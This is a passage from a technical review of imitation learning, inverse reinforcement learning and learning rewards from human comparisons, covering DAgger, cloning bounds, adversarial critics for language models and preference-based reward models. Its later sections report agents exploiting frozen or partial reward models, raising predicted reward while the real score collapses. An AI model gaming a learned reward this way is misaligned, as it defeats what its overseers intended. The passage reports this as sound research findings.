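DAgger is hard to use with real robots and people because running a half-trained policy can put a robot in unsafe positions, and people find it hard to give good corrections when control keeps switching between them and the machine (Wang and Kantor, 2026). Many systems let the person decide when to take over, which improves the corrections but means they cover states less typical of the policy's own mistakes. Wang and Kantor's *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* instead estimates from the recorded corrections how far the policy tends to stray, and generates extra examples of returning to the demonstrated path.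 In simulated tests, where a planning program stood in for the person, this worked as well as adding artificial noise at the level that proved best in hindsight.

### A test with equal numbers of labels

DAgger normally trains on more labels than the cloned policy it started from, so any improvement might come from having more data rather than from having data in the right states. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*.

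Their task is to push objects on a crowded surface until a gripper has room to grasp one of them. A single push changes which objects touch, so a small deviation can soon lead to an arrangement that no demonstration contains. The demonstrator was a program that had learned the task in simulation, knowing every object's position. The learner saw only the objects that the robot's arm wasn't hiding, along with a plan that the demonstrator had computed before the arm moved. The researchers shifted the objects slightly after making the plan, so replaying it worked in only 43.4% of scenes.

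The table gives success rates in 511 new simulated scenes, averaged over three training runs.

| Number of labels | Labels only from the demonstrator's states | Labels that include the learner's states |
|---|---|---|
| 26,373 | 66.7% | 87.8% |
| 111,555 | 78.8% | 90.7% |

The number of training updates was the same throughout. The bottom right cell uses the original demonstrations plus data from three rounds of DAgger.

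With equal numbers of labels, DAgger outperformed training on demonstrations alone by 21.1 points at the smaller budget (95% confidence interval 18.3 to 23.9) and 11.9 points at the larger one (9.5 to 14.4). Comparing demonstrations at the smaller budget (66.7%) with DAgger at the larger one (90.7%) would credit DAgger with 24 points, but 12.1 of those would have come from using more than four times as many demonstration labels, with no interaction. Training with 26,373 labels from the learner's states also gave better results than training with 111,555 from the demonstrator's.

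This is strong evidence that where the labels come from matters, at least for this task. It is weaker evidence about how much effort the labeling takes, because the demonstrator was a program that could answer at any moment, whereas a person might need much longer to judge an unfamiliar arrangement than to continue a demonstration. The smaller label count also probably leaves out some labels, because in the researchers' procedure the learner trains on demonstrations before it visits any states of its own.

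### The case that cloning is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the quadratic penalty comes largely from how earlier researchers analysed cloning. They study log-loss, which equals log(1/p) when the learner gives probability p to the demonstrator's action. Minimising log-loss is the same as maximum likelihood training.

For a demonstrator that always takes the same action in a given state, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

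loss compared with the demonstrator ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers, and n is the number of complete demonstrations. The number of steps, T, doesn't appear in the bound. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 8.5% of the largest possible reward, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals T, and the bound grows in proportion to T rather than T².

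The proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. Let ρ be the share of runs in which the learner and the demonstrator would disagree at least once. The loss in a run with a disagreement is at most R, so the average loss is at most Rρ. Until the first disagreement, the learner is in the same states as the demonstrator would be, so ρ is the same whether it is measured on the demonstrator's runs or the learner's. The calculation therefore doesn't need to include the unfamiliar states after the first mistake.

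This is consistent with the εT² formula, which allows for the worst case, where errors at different steps all fall in different runs and ρ is as large as Tε. Log-loss controls ρ directly. Apart from the randomness of the environment, the probability a policy gives to a whole run is the product of its probabilities at each step, so a serious error at one step makes the whole demonstration unlikely even if the policy's average accuracy is good.

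Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction can't improve on this in general. They construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which any learner loses an amount of order T/n. This holds even if mistakes are easy to recover from and the learner can ask the demonstrator what to do in every state it reaches. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't noticeably increase the loss from cloning.

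The result assumes that one of the learner's candidate policies is the demonstrator's own. This was true by design in the experiments, because the imitator used the same type of network as the demonstrator. The result also assumes that the learner applies one rule at every step, as practical systems usually do. If it has to learn a separate rule for each step, log |Π| grows with T and the quadratic penalty returns. If the demonstrator varies its choices, the loss can shrink only as 1/√n, and interaction doesn't remove this limit in general.

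### What remains of the case for interaction

Foster and colleagues count complete demonstrations, and count a run that the demonstrator has labelled throughout as equivalent to one of them. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels instead. Their version of DAgger asks about one random state in each trial run and updates the policy before the next run. Its loss is at most of order

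uT log |Π| / N

for N labels. If an interactive label costs C times as much as a label in an ordinary demonstration, this guarantee is better than the one for cloning when C is well below R/u. For a task of 1,000 steps with R = 1,000 and u = 5, the interactive label could cost many times more and still be worth it, up to a limit of about 200. C has to include the cost of a trial run, since each label needs one. In four simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps, the method matched or beat cloning on several of them with half as many labels, and the advantage was smaller on the easier tasks.

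Li and Zhang keep the assumption that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. Without it, compounding errors return. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when no candidate policy matches the demonstrator's exactly, any training objective of the usual next-token kind can produce a policy worse than the best candidate by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. The data contain enough information to avoid this growth, so the obstacle is finding an efficient method that uses that information.

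A learner that sees less than its demonstrator usually can't copy it exactly. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments with such learners in which the loss from cloning grew strongly with the length of the task, while DAgger's grew less. Foster and colleagues had found little growth in similar tasks where an exact copy was possible, which suggests that the difference in what the learner and demonstrator see causes more of the compounding than a shortage of data does. This difference may also explain why the learner's own states were so valuable in the object-retrieval experiment, where the demonstrator could see objects that the arm hid from the learner.

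The log-loss result also doesn't apply to robots that choose exact forces or angles, because a learner can pick the same word as its demonstrator but will almost never produce the same number. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that these errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the demonstrator acts smoothly and the system settles by itself after a disturbance. For example, an error that grows by 10% per step is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

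The proof uses two possible systems that look the same in the demonstrations. The corrections that stabilise one of them destabilise the other, so a learner that copies the demonstrator closely risks applying the wrong ones. The problem affects every method that relies on demonstrations alone, including IRL without trial runs, as long as the learned policy is smooth and has at most a fixed amount of randomness. Knowing how the system responds removes the problem in principle. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states can also remove it, as can policies that commit to a sequence of several actions at a time.

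Such worst cases needn't be typical. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also has continuous actions, and cloning still worked on longer tasks. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examines why robots often do better when they carry out several planned actions before looking again. Compounding errors, which some researchers give as the reason, played a large part only with the smallest dataset, of 100 demonstrations. With more data, it mattered more whether the demonstrator's choices depended on anything besides the current state.

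The case for interaction is stronger again when the demonstrator's answers contain random errors, the setting studied in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026). There, learning from a fixed dataset can become exponentially harder as the task gets longer, while the difficulty grows at most polynomially for a learner that asks about the states it reaches itself.

Cloning does not always suffer a quadratic penalty, so the case for interaction depends on the particular task. For example, the learner may be unable to copy its demonstrator exactly, the physics may be unstable, the labels may be noisy, or answering questions may take less effort than giving full demonstrations. Many practical tasks have at least one of these features, but none may be present when a language model learns from plenty of clean examples by a model of the same type.

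### What the demonstrator cannot add

DAgger assumes that the demonstrator answers as well in the learner's states as in its own. On-policy distillation, a method for training language models, relies on a similar assumption. A student model writes its own attempts, and a stronger teacher model scores every token (a word or piece of a word). *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) points out that a teacher may solve problems well from scratch and still give poor guidance halfway through a student's flawed reasoning.

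*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tests this for models that carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers took states from late in the student's runs, where the student and teacher disagreed most, and let the teacher take over. In every environment, the teacher did better from those states than the student had. So the student reaching states the teacher can't handle doesn't fully explain why this kind of training goes wrong. A teacher that can finish a task can't necessarily score another model's next step well.

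Even a demonstrator that answers consistently in every state can only show what it would do itself. As with feature matching, the bounds for cloning and DAgger compare the learner only with the demonstrator. In the object-retrieval experiment, the demonstrator succeeded in 96.7% of scenes and the learner in 90.7%. If the learner copied the demonstrator better, its success rate would approach 96.7%.

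DAgger would therefore teach the courier with three roads its demonstrator's mistake. The demonstrator still advises going left at the fork and turning back at the bridge. The better the courier learns to follow this advice, the more reliably it ends up on the road worth 6 instead of the one worth 10.

Asking the demonstrator for more detail might not help either. Foster and colleagues describe tasks where learning becomes much faster if the demonstrator gives the value of every available action instead of naming one action. But these values assume that the demonstrator takes over after the action. This demonstrator would turn back at the bridge, so even an exact value for the right road would leave out the reward of 10 at the end of it.

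## Exploring under a reward inferred from demonstrations

Without more help from the demonstrator, the courier can also drive roads the demonstrator never took, see where they lead, and judge each trip by a reward function inferred from the original record. Its learning about the roads is then closed-loop, because its own trips determine what it learns, but everything it knows about the goal still comes from the fixed demonstrations.

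### The adversarial loop

The most common method of this kind is adversarial IRL. It resembles Syed and Schapire's game, in which an opponent picks the reward that makes the learner look worst compared with the demonstrator. Here the opponent, or critic, is usually a neural network, and the learner improves its policy through trials instead of calculating it from known transition probabilities. The loop has four steps:

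1. The agent runs its current policy and records what happens.
2. The critic compares these runs with the demonstrations. It raises the reward for behaviour that is more common in the demonstrations and lowers it for behaviour that is more common in the agent's runs.
3. The agent uses reinforcement learning to improve its policy under the new reward.
4. The agent and the critic repeat steps 1 to 3 until the critic can no longer find a difference.

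Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, write the aim as

min over π, max over r, of J(π_E, r) − J(π, r)

where J(π, r) is the total reward that policy π earns under r, and π_E is the demonstrator's policy. As in feature matching, a small difference means that the agent nearly matches the demonstrator, provided the true reward is one of the candidates. To avoid chasing each other in circles, at least one of the two players has to respond to the whole history of the game, not just to the other's last move.

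Suppose the courier starts by taking the three roads equally often. The demonstrator always goes left, so the critic raises the reward for the left road and lowers it for the other two. The courier then takes the left road more often. Once it goes left on every trip, it matches the demonstrator and the critic stops changing the reward.

### What the trials can correct

This loop can fix mistakes that would persist if the learner inferred a reward once and then optimised it. Suppose the first inferred reward favours any quick trip, and the courier discovers the shortcut across somebody's garden. If the critic's data include whether a trip crosses the garden, the critic lowers the reward for crossing, because the courier does it on every trip and the demonstrator never does.

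The critic also lowers the reward for the right road when the courier tries it, because the demonstrator never took that road either. The limit of 20/7 from the two-world example therefore still applies, however many unrewarded trips the courier makes.

The agent can still beat its demonstrator if the candidate rewards already favour the new behaviour, as they did in Syed and Schapire's work, where speed and quietness both counted as good. Trials can also help the agent work around its own weaknesses. In an example by Swamy and colleagues, an agent moves along a strip with three rows and has to stay in the top two. The demonstrator keeps to the middle row. Suppose the agent's policy for the second step slips down a row 10% of the time, and its later policy never moves back up. If the agent copies the demonstrator's first step, it loses an average of 9.9 on a strip of 100 steps. Through trial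 runs, it can learn to move up first, so that a slip only takes it to the middle row and it loses nothing. But this works only if the candidate rewards treat the top two rows alike, because otherwise the critic could penalise the agent for leaving the middle.

### The cost of exploration

Each round of the loop contains a full reinforcement learning problem, which can be extremely slow to solve. Swamy and colleagues demonstrate this with a binary tree, where the agent chooses left or right at each of T forks and only one of the 2^T endpoints carries a reward. The demonstrator always turns left. In each round, the critic places rewards at certain endpoints, and the agent can find these only by reaching them. Twenty forks give about a million endpoints, and 30 give more than a billion. They prove that standard IRL needs a number of steps at least proportional to the number of endpoints to get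 within half of the best possible reward.

Behaviour cloning would solve the same tree after one demonstration by turning left every time. The demonstrations therefore contain all the information needed, but the reinforcement learning step does not use the route they show and searches from the top of the tree.

The solution is to start trials from states in the demonstrations. A simulator places the agent at the last fork on the demonstrated route, where the agent tries both turns and keeps the better one. The agent then starts from the fork before that, tries both turns, and follows the choice it has already made for the rest of the route. With 20 forks, this takes 40 short runs instead of about a million. For general tasks, Swamy and colleagues prove that the number of steps in each round of their method grows with the cube of the task's length rather than exponentially.

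The disadvantage is that the agent practises in states the demonstrator visited rather than those its own mistakes lead to, so errors can compound again and the worst-case loss grows with T². Swamy and colleagues therefore mix trials that start from demonstrated states with trials that start from the normal start. If the agent's average error is ε₁ in the first kind of trial and ε₂ in the second, its loss is at most the smaller of ε₁T² and ε₂T.

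They tested the mixture on three simulated walking tasks and two mazes, with 25 demonstrations for each walking task. Cloning already matched the demonstrator on the walking tasks, so they made those tasks harder by sometimes replacing the agent's action with a random one. Their method beat both cloning and IRL without resets on four of the five tasks. Starting half the trials from demonstrated states worked best for walking, while starting every trial from a demonstrated state worked best in the mazes, where the main difficulty was finding the goal.

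Resets require a simulator that can start from any state. They are easy for a language model, which can continue from the first half of a demonstrated answer, but a real car cannot be started in the middle of a skid.

### When the agent cannot behave like the demonstrator

Resets are less useful if the agent can't reach the demonstrated states by itself. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot learning to dunk a basketball. A simulator can start the robot near the rim, where it learns to put the ball in the hoop. If the robot can't jump that high, this practice is wasted, and it should learn a layup instead.

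A theorem shows how hard the general problem is. For tasks with H steps and two actions per step, there are sets of up to 2^H policies, without the demonstrator's policy, in which finding a nearly optimal policy takes a number of queries proportional to the size of the set. With 30 steps, such a set can contain about a billion policies. The result holds even if the agent can start trials in any state and observe the true reward, or ask the demonstrator for the exact value of any action. An agent with only a fixed set of demonstrations has less information.

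Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also describe a method that compares every pair of available policies and selects one whose behaviour is close to the demonstrations. It needs few demonstrations, and its loss grows only linearly with the length of the task. However, the search is difficult because it requires known transition probabilities and, for a million policies, about 500 billion comparisons.

To get a practical guarantee, they add a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. Let A(s, a) be the advantage of action a in state s, meaning the extra total reward from taking a once and then following the current policy. The condition limits this error:

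ε_Π = max over π and r of [average of max_a A(s, a) − max over π′ of the average of A(s, π′(s))]

Both averages are over the demonstrated states. The first is the improvement the agent could make if it could choose the best action separately in each state. The second is the improvement it can make with a single policy it can run. The difference is small if the agent can always find a good alternative to an action it can't perform, whatever its current policy and whichever candidate reward the critic chooses. The agent doesn't need to be able to copy the demonstrator exactly.

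With unlimited demonstrations, the agent's loss compared with the demonstrator is then at most

Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln |R| / n)

where ε is the error in each policy improvement, |R| is the number of candidate rewards, and n is the number of rounds. More trials can reduce the second term and more rounds can reduce the third, but the first depends on what the agent is able to do. For a task of 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, ε_Π = 0.05 allows a loss of 5. Keeping the second term to 5 as well requires ε to be at most 0.0005. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues consider the condition met if ε_Π doesn't grow with the length of the task, but a constant value of 1 already allows the agent to lose the entire reward of 100. A useful guarantee needs a much smaller value.

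They also suggest starting some trials from states visited by a weaker policy that the agent could copy, such as earlier attempts by the same robot. These attempts don't have to be good, because the critic still learns the reward only from the demonstrator. In their experiments, these starting states improved the results when they covered the states that the agent's best available policy would visit.

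### Estimating the reward set offline and online

The methods above search for a good policy. Other researchers use exploration to estimate the feasible reward set. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proves that even an infinitely large fixed dataset can't determine this set unless it covers every relevant state and action. To check whether a reward function makes the demonstrator optimal, the learner has to know where the actions the demonstrator rejected would have led.

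Suppose the left road ends at customer A, and the record doesn't show whether the right road ends at customer B or customer C. The demonstrator goes left. A reward function that assigns 6 to A, 2 to B and 3 to C makes going left optimal whether the right road leads to B or C. If the function assigns 10 to B instead, going left is optimal only if the right road leads to C. If it assigns 10 to B and 8 to C, going left is never optimal.

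Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two sets. The inner set contains only reward functions that fit the demonstrator in every environment consistent with the data, such as the first one in the example. The outer set also contains those that fit in at least one such environment, such as the second. The true feasible set lies between the two, and they prove that no tighter limits are possible from the same data. One trip along the right road would show whether the second function belongs in the feasible set, but not which function in the set is the true one.

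*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* sets a different target for fixed data, which is to estimate the feasible rewards accurately for the policies that the data cover. If a policy takes an action in a state in 50% of runs and the dataset includes that choice in 5%, the ratio of the two is 10. The number of runs the learner needs grows with the average of these ratios. If the dataset never includes the choice, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. The method also lowers its estimated rewards where data are scarce, so that estimation errors don't lead a later policy there.

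An online learner can create its own coverage. The paper's online method first explores without any reward to learn how to reach as many states as possible, then collects expert feedback in the states it reaches. Its estimates are accurate for all policies at once, and the number of runs it needs depends on the number of actions instead of the coverage ratio. An earlier online method, AceIRL by Lindner and colleagues, needs about the same number of runs when any reward function is possible. However, the later paper shows that AceIRL's measure of error can be zero for two problems whose feasible reward sets are far apart.

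| Method | Access | What it estimates | Coverage it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazzati and colleagues | Fixed data from the demonstrator and from a second policy | Inner and outer limits on the feasible set | The second policy must sometimes take the demonstrator's actions; the limits are sure to meet only with full coverage |
| *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, offline | Fixed data with expert feedback in each recorded state | Feasible rewards, accurate for chosen policies | The data must include what those policies do |
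| The same paper, online | Trials with expert feedback in each state the agent reaches | Feasible rewards, accurate for all policies | None in advance |
| AceIRL | The same as the online method above | The transition probabilities and the demonstrator's policy, which together imply a reward set | None in advance |

The two online methods have an advantage over adversarial IRL because they receive new information from the demonstrator wherever the agent goes. Lazzati and colleagues object that such free access to the demonstrator is far from realistic.

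### A learned critic for language models

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025; ICML 2026) provide the most direct comparison of copying demonstrations, exploring under a reward learned from them, and exploring with a verifier. They trained small language models to reason before answering, using demonstrations that contain answers but no reasoning. Maximum likelihood is hard to apply directly here because the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could produce it. Their method, RARO, uses adversarial IRL to pursue the maximum likelihood objective.

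In each round, the model writes its reasoning and an answer to a question. The same network then acts as the critic, comparing the model's answer with the demonstrator's and either identifying which is the demonstrator's or declaring a tie. In the mathematical tasks, the critic earns 1 for a correct pick and 0.55 for a tie. The model earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the demonstrator's and 0.6 for a tie. Reinforcement learning trains both roles together.

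The table shows the percentage of problems solved in two of the tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and the demonstrations are solutions by GPT-5. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 varied maths problems.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 2.0 | 44.2 |
| Supervised training on the demonstrations | 40.7 | 42.3 |
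| Exploration under a learned reward (RARO) | 54.4 | 57.5 |
| Exploration with a verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 |

RARO outscored supervised training by 13.7 points on Countdown and 15.2 on DeepMath. This comparison is meant to measure what exploration adds when the demonstrations stay the same, but it also changes whether the model learns to reason, because supervised training used only the answers. Much of RARO's lead depends on having room to reason. On Countdown, the supervised model scored 40.7% regardless of its token limit, while RARO scored 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens and 54.4% with 2,048.

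Cai and colleagues also tried supervised training on reasoning that the original model wrote for each answer. The trained model scored 12.5% on Countdown but 48.6% on DeepMath, which reduces RARO's lead on DeepMath to 8.9 points. The original model may have been too weak to write useful reasoning. DeepMath includes better examples of reasoning, but Cai and colleagues removed them because RARO can't use them, so the experiment doesn't show how RARO compares with supervised training on good reasoning.

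Another complication is that the critic sees the demonstrator's answer during training. On DeepMath, this is the correct final answer, so the critic can grade the model's answers by checking them against it. When the critic had to judge each answer alone, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 41.3% to 36.9%, close to the 35.7% from supervised training. The critic's training also became less stable without the comparison, so losing access to the correct answer may not explain the whole drop.

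The critic learned more than how to match answers to a key. After training, Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used its critic to choose among them in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%, even though the critic saw no demonstrator's answer in these comparisons.

Exploration with a verifier scored 3.3 points higher than RARO on Countdown and 8.7 points higher on DeepMath. These differences show how much performance the model lost by using a learned critic instead of a reliable check. They don't isolate the value of new information about the goal, because on DeepMath both methods compare the model's answer with the same correct answer. On Countdown, the question states the rule, and the critic can do the arithmetic, which is much easier than finding a solution. The Countdown difference is only about 1.5 times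 its standard error, so it could be due to chance. RARO also learns more slowly, because the critic has to become useful before it can guide the model.

The demonstrations in both tasks were reliable. GPT-5 failed on some Countdown problems, but the researchers discarded those, so a model that matched the demonstrator perfectly would score 100%. RARO's gains therefore show that exploration can bring a learner closer to a good demonstrator, but not that it can find better answers than the demonstrator's.

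The poetry task used to test RARO has no answer key. The demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better than the original. The 7-billion-parameter model won 25.0% of comparisons after RARO and 5.9% after supervised training. A model that imitated the poets perfectly would win about half, so this one fell well short of them by this judge's standards.

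### Rewards for reasoning steps

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) gives supervised training a better chance, because its demonstrations include full reasoning. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a separate critic to score the tokens in a chain of reasoning. The critic's good examples include the model's own reasoning whenever its final answer matches the expert's. The bad examples include reasoning that leads to a different answer and expert reasoning to which the researchers added errors. If all expert text were labelled good and all model text bad, the critic might learn to recognise the expert's style. Like RARO's critic, this one relies on the expert's answers as a key.

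The R-AIRL experiments covered three models and three datasets: school arithmetic (GSM8K), questions from many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical questions (MedReason). Each combination was tried with a critic that scored only the last token, one that scored every fifteenth token, and one that scored every token. With the best of the three critics, R-AIRL beat supervised training in seven of the nine combinations. Choosing the best of three favours R-AIRL somewhat, and some of the wins were small. On MedReason, for instance, Qwen3-4B scored 69.2% with R-AIRL and 67.4% with supervised training, with confidence intervals wider than the difference.

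The results were strongest on arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B, from the same model family that Cai and colleagues used, scored 70.1% after supervised training and 85.8% with a critic that scored only the last token. But Llama3.1-8B did worse with R-AIRL than with supervised training on both of the other datasets. Its best R-AIRL score on MMLU-Pro was 43.3%, compared with 47.2%.

More detailed rewards often made training worse. When the critic scored every token, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on arithmetic fell to 38.4%, far below its accuracy after supervised training. Fanconi and colleagues found detailed scores more useful for locating mistakes than for training, and their critics located mistakes with up to 86.1% accuracy. Using a critic to choose among 16 answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points.

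RARO beat supervised training on every task and model size that Cai and colleagues reported, while R-AIRL's results were mixed. One possible reason is that R-AIRL was compared with supervised training on complete reasoning, which gives a model much more to copy than answers alone do. But the two experiments also used different critics, datasets and models, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from the demonstrations.

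## Experiments with feedback on the agent's own behaviour

A critic trained on demonstrations measures only how the agent's behaviour differs from the demonstrator's, but a person who watches the agent can judge attempts that no demonstrator made. For example, a dispatcher who has seen both trips tells the courier that the right-hand road is better than the left-hand one.

### How comparisons train a reward model

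Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can judge all of it. Researchers therefore ask people about a small sample of the behaviour and train a reward model, a network that predicts the reward for everything else. People usually find it easier to compare two attempts than to score each one consistently. To turn comparisons into rewards, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, the same formula that T-REX applied to ranked demonstrations:

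P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the total predicted reward of behaviour A. Suppose the courier's reward model gives the left trip 6 and the right trip 5. The predicted probability that the dispatcher prefers the right trip is then 27%. If the dispatcher prefers it, the training error is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training adjusts the network to reduce this error. Predicted rewards of 6 for the left trip and 7 for the right would raise the probability to 73% and lower the error to 0.31.

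Scores of 106 and 107 would work equally well, because only the difference matters. If the dispatcher always prefers the right trip, training keeps pushing the scores apart, so the learner finds out which road is better but not by how much. A dispatcher who chose the right trip in only 73% of comparisons would reveal more, as demonstrators who vary their choices do, because the best-fitting difference would be about 1.

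### Backflips and Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this method could train neural networks on complex tasks. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning improves its policy under the predicted reward.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person says which is better.
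3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.

The program favours pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree. The researchers assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of a preference never exceeds 95%.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested its method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, without showing the agent the true reward or indirect clues to it, such as a game ending when the player dies. On the robot tasks, the agent did nearly as well with 700 comparisons as with the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent improved on most of them and matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some, but it never got past the first level of Q\*bert. People took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours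 of their time.

Agents sometimes learned better from human judgements than from the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, an agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom sees what earns points. The human judges preferred clips in which it made any progress towards overtaking. Their comparisons therefore helped the agent learn how to reach the goal as well as what the goal was.

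The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Writing a reward function for a backflip is hard, and so is demonstrating one by controlling the robot's joints, but anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, and the evidence is a video instead of a score. Even so, the result shows that people can teach behaviour they can recognise but not demonstrate.

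### When all the questions come early

Christiano and colleagues also tested whether the comparisons have to continue during training. They replaced the human judge with a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward. In one version, the agent received all its comparisons at the start of training, and in the other it received them throughout. Both versions used 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

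Questions asked early in training gave poor results. In Pong, where players score by getting the ball past their opponent, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It kept returning the ball in the same way, in rallies that could go on forever. This is probably because a beginner loses almost every point, so clips of its play show a lot about losing and very little about winning. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and the agent optimised that part.

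Christiano and colleagues concluded that humans generally have to give feedback during learning rather than before it. The judge in this test made no mistakes, so bad labels can't explain the failure. However, clips from an untrained agent are about the least informative fixed dataset one could choose. The test is strong evidence against relying on feedback about early behaviour, but it doesn't show that every fixed set of comparisons would fail.

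### Freezing a successful reward model

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) includes a fairer test, in which the reward model had already been trained on good play. The study combined both kinds of human input. Its agent first imitated an expert's recorded games and then improved under a reward model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons of the agent's own play. Most of the comparisons again came from a program with access to the true score.

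Combining demonstrations with comparisons worked better than using either alone. With only about 1,000 comparisons, the agent outperformed pure imitation in seven of nine games and reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro. The demonstrations mattered most in games where random play rarely earns any reward. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress, because the judge saw almost no behaviour worth preferring.

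To test whether the reward models still needed updating, the researchers froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though having a fully trained reward model from the first step should have made learning easier. The predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model overrated.

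In the original runs, such behaviour would have appeared in the clips once the agent used it often, and the judge could then have marked it down. Ibarz and colleagues found that the agent persistently exploited the reward model only when they froze it. Updating the model did not fully prevent exploitation, since the score sometimes fell temporarily even in the original runs, especially when the labels contained errors.

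They report no comparable collapse in the other six games, Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest, although the frozen model was never significantly better than the updated one. In Pong, questions asked early in training had led to endless rallies, so a frozen reward model was apparently good enough once its comparisons included competent play. That wasn't enough in Hero, because a new agent can find loopholes that the first one never used.

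Human contractors judged about as well as the program in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting rewards could trap it in pointless repetition.

### Asking about recorded behaviour

Fresh feedback doesn't have to be about what the agent has just done. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ask people about clips from a fixed archive. Their method, OPRL, has four steps:

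1. Train several reward models on a few comparisons.
2. Search the archive for the pair of clips on which the models disagree most, and ask a person to compare them.
3. Retrain the models with the new answer, and return to step 2 until the questions run out.
4. Use the learned reward to score every step in the archive, and compute a policy from the scored archive without any new trials.

The measure of disagreement is p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that predict the first clip will win. It is 0.25 when the models split evenly, 0.09 when nine out of ten agree, and 0 when they all agree.

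Well-chosen questions led to clearly better policies than random questions in two mazes. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy computed from the archive with the true reward gets 100. In the smaller maze, OPRL scored 93.5 after 10 comparisons, while random questions scored 78.2. In the larger maze, OPRL scored 86.4 after 15 comparisons, while random questions scored 71.6.

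OPRL also learned behaviour that the recordings never showed in full. In an open maze, the recordings contained only trips between random points, but people's comparisons taught the agent to go round and round the maze. All six participants in a user study managed to teach this. In another test, the recordings showed a cart that moved at random and kept a pole upright and in view for an average of 23 out of 200 steps. The policy that OPRL learned from them kept the pole upright and in view for 111 steps.

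The Pong agent failed with fixed clips, but the maze archive already contained every segment of a circular route. The method can't help if the archive lacks a segment the route needs.

Tests on recorded data can make a reward model look better than it is. Shin and colleagues found that scores on many standard benchmarks barely depend on the reward. In one hopping-robot task, training with the true reward gave a score of 1,152, while training with the same reward at every step gave 1,193. Algorithms that learn from recordings often stay close to the recorded behaviour, so good recordings can produce a good policy under almost any reward. Shin and colleagues therefore based their main comparison on tasks where a constant reward did substantially worse than the true reward.

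The reward models in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but they all led to policies of similar quality on 12 tasks from the same benchmark collection. Choosing better questions can improve the reward model without improving the agent's behaviour.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

An agent can also get feedback on behaviour that has never happened, which is useful when trying that behaviour could be disastrous. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues point out in *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* that a self-driving car learning by trial and error would have to drive off a cliff to learn that it shouldn't.

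*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced ReQueST, a method in which a person gives feedback on imagined behaviour before the agent acts. ReQueST first uses data from earlier behaviour to learn to predict how the environment responds to actions. It then generates four kinds of imagined run for the person to label with rewards: runs with high predicted reward, runs with low predicted reward, runs on which several reward models disagree, and runs unlike anything the person has labelled.

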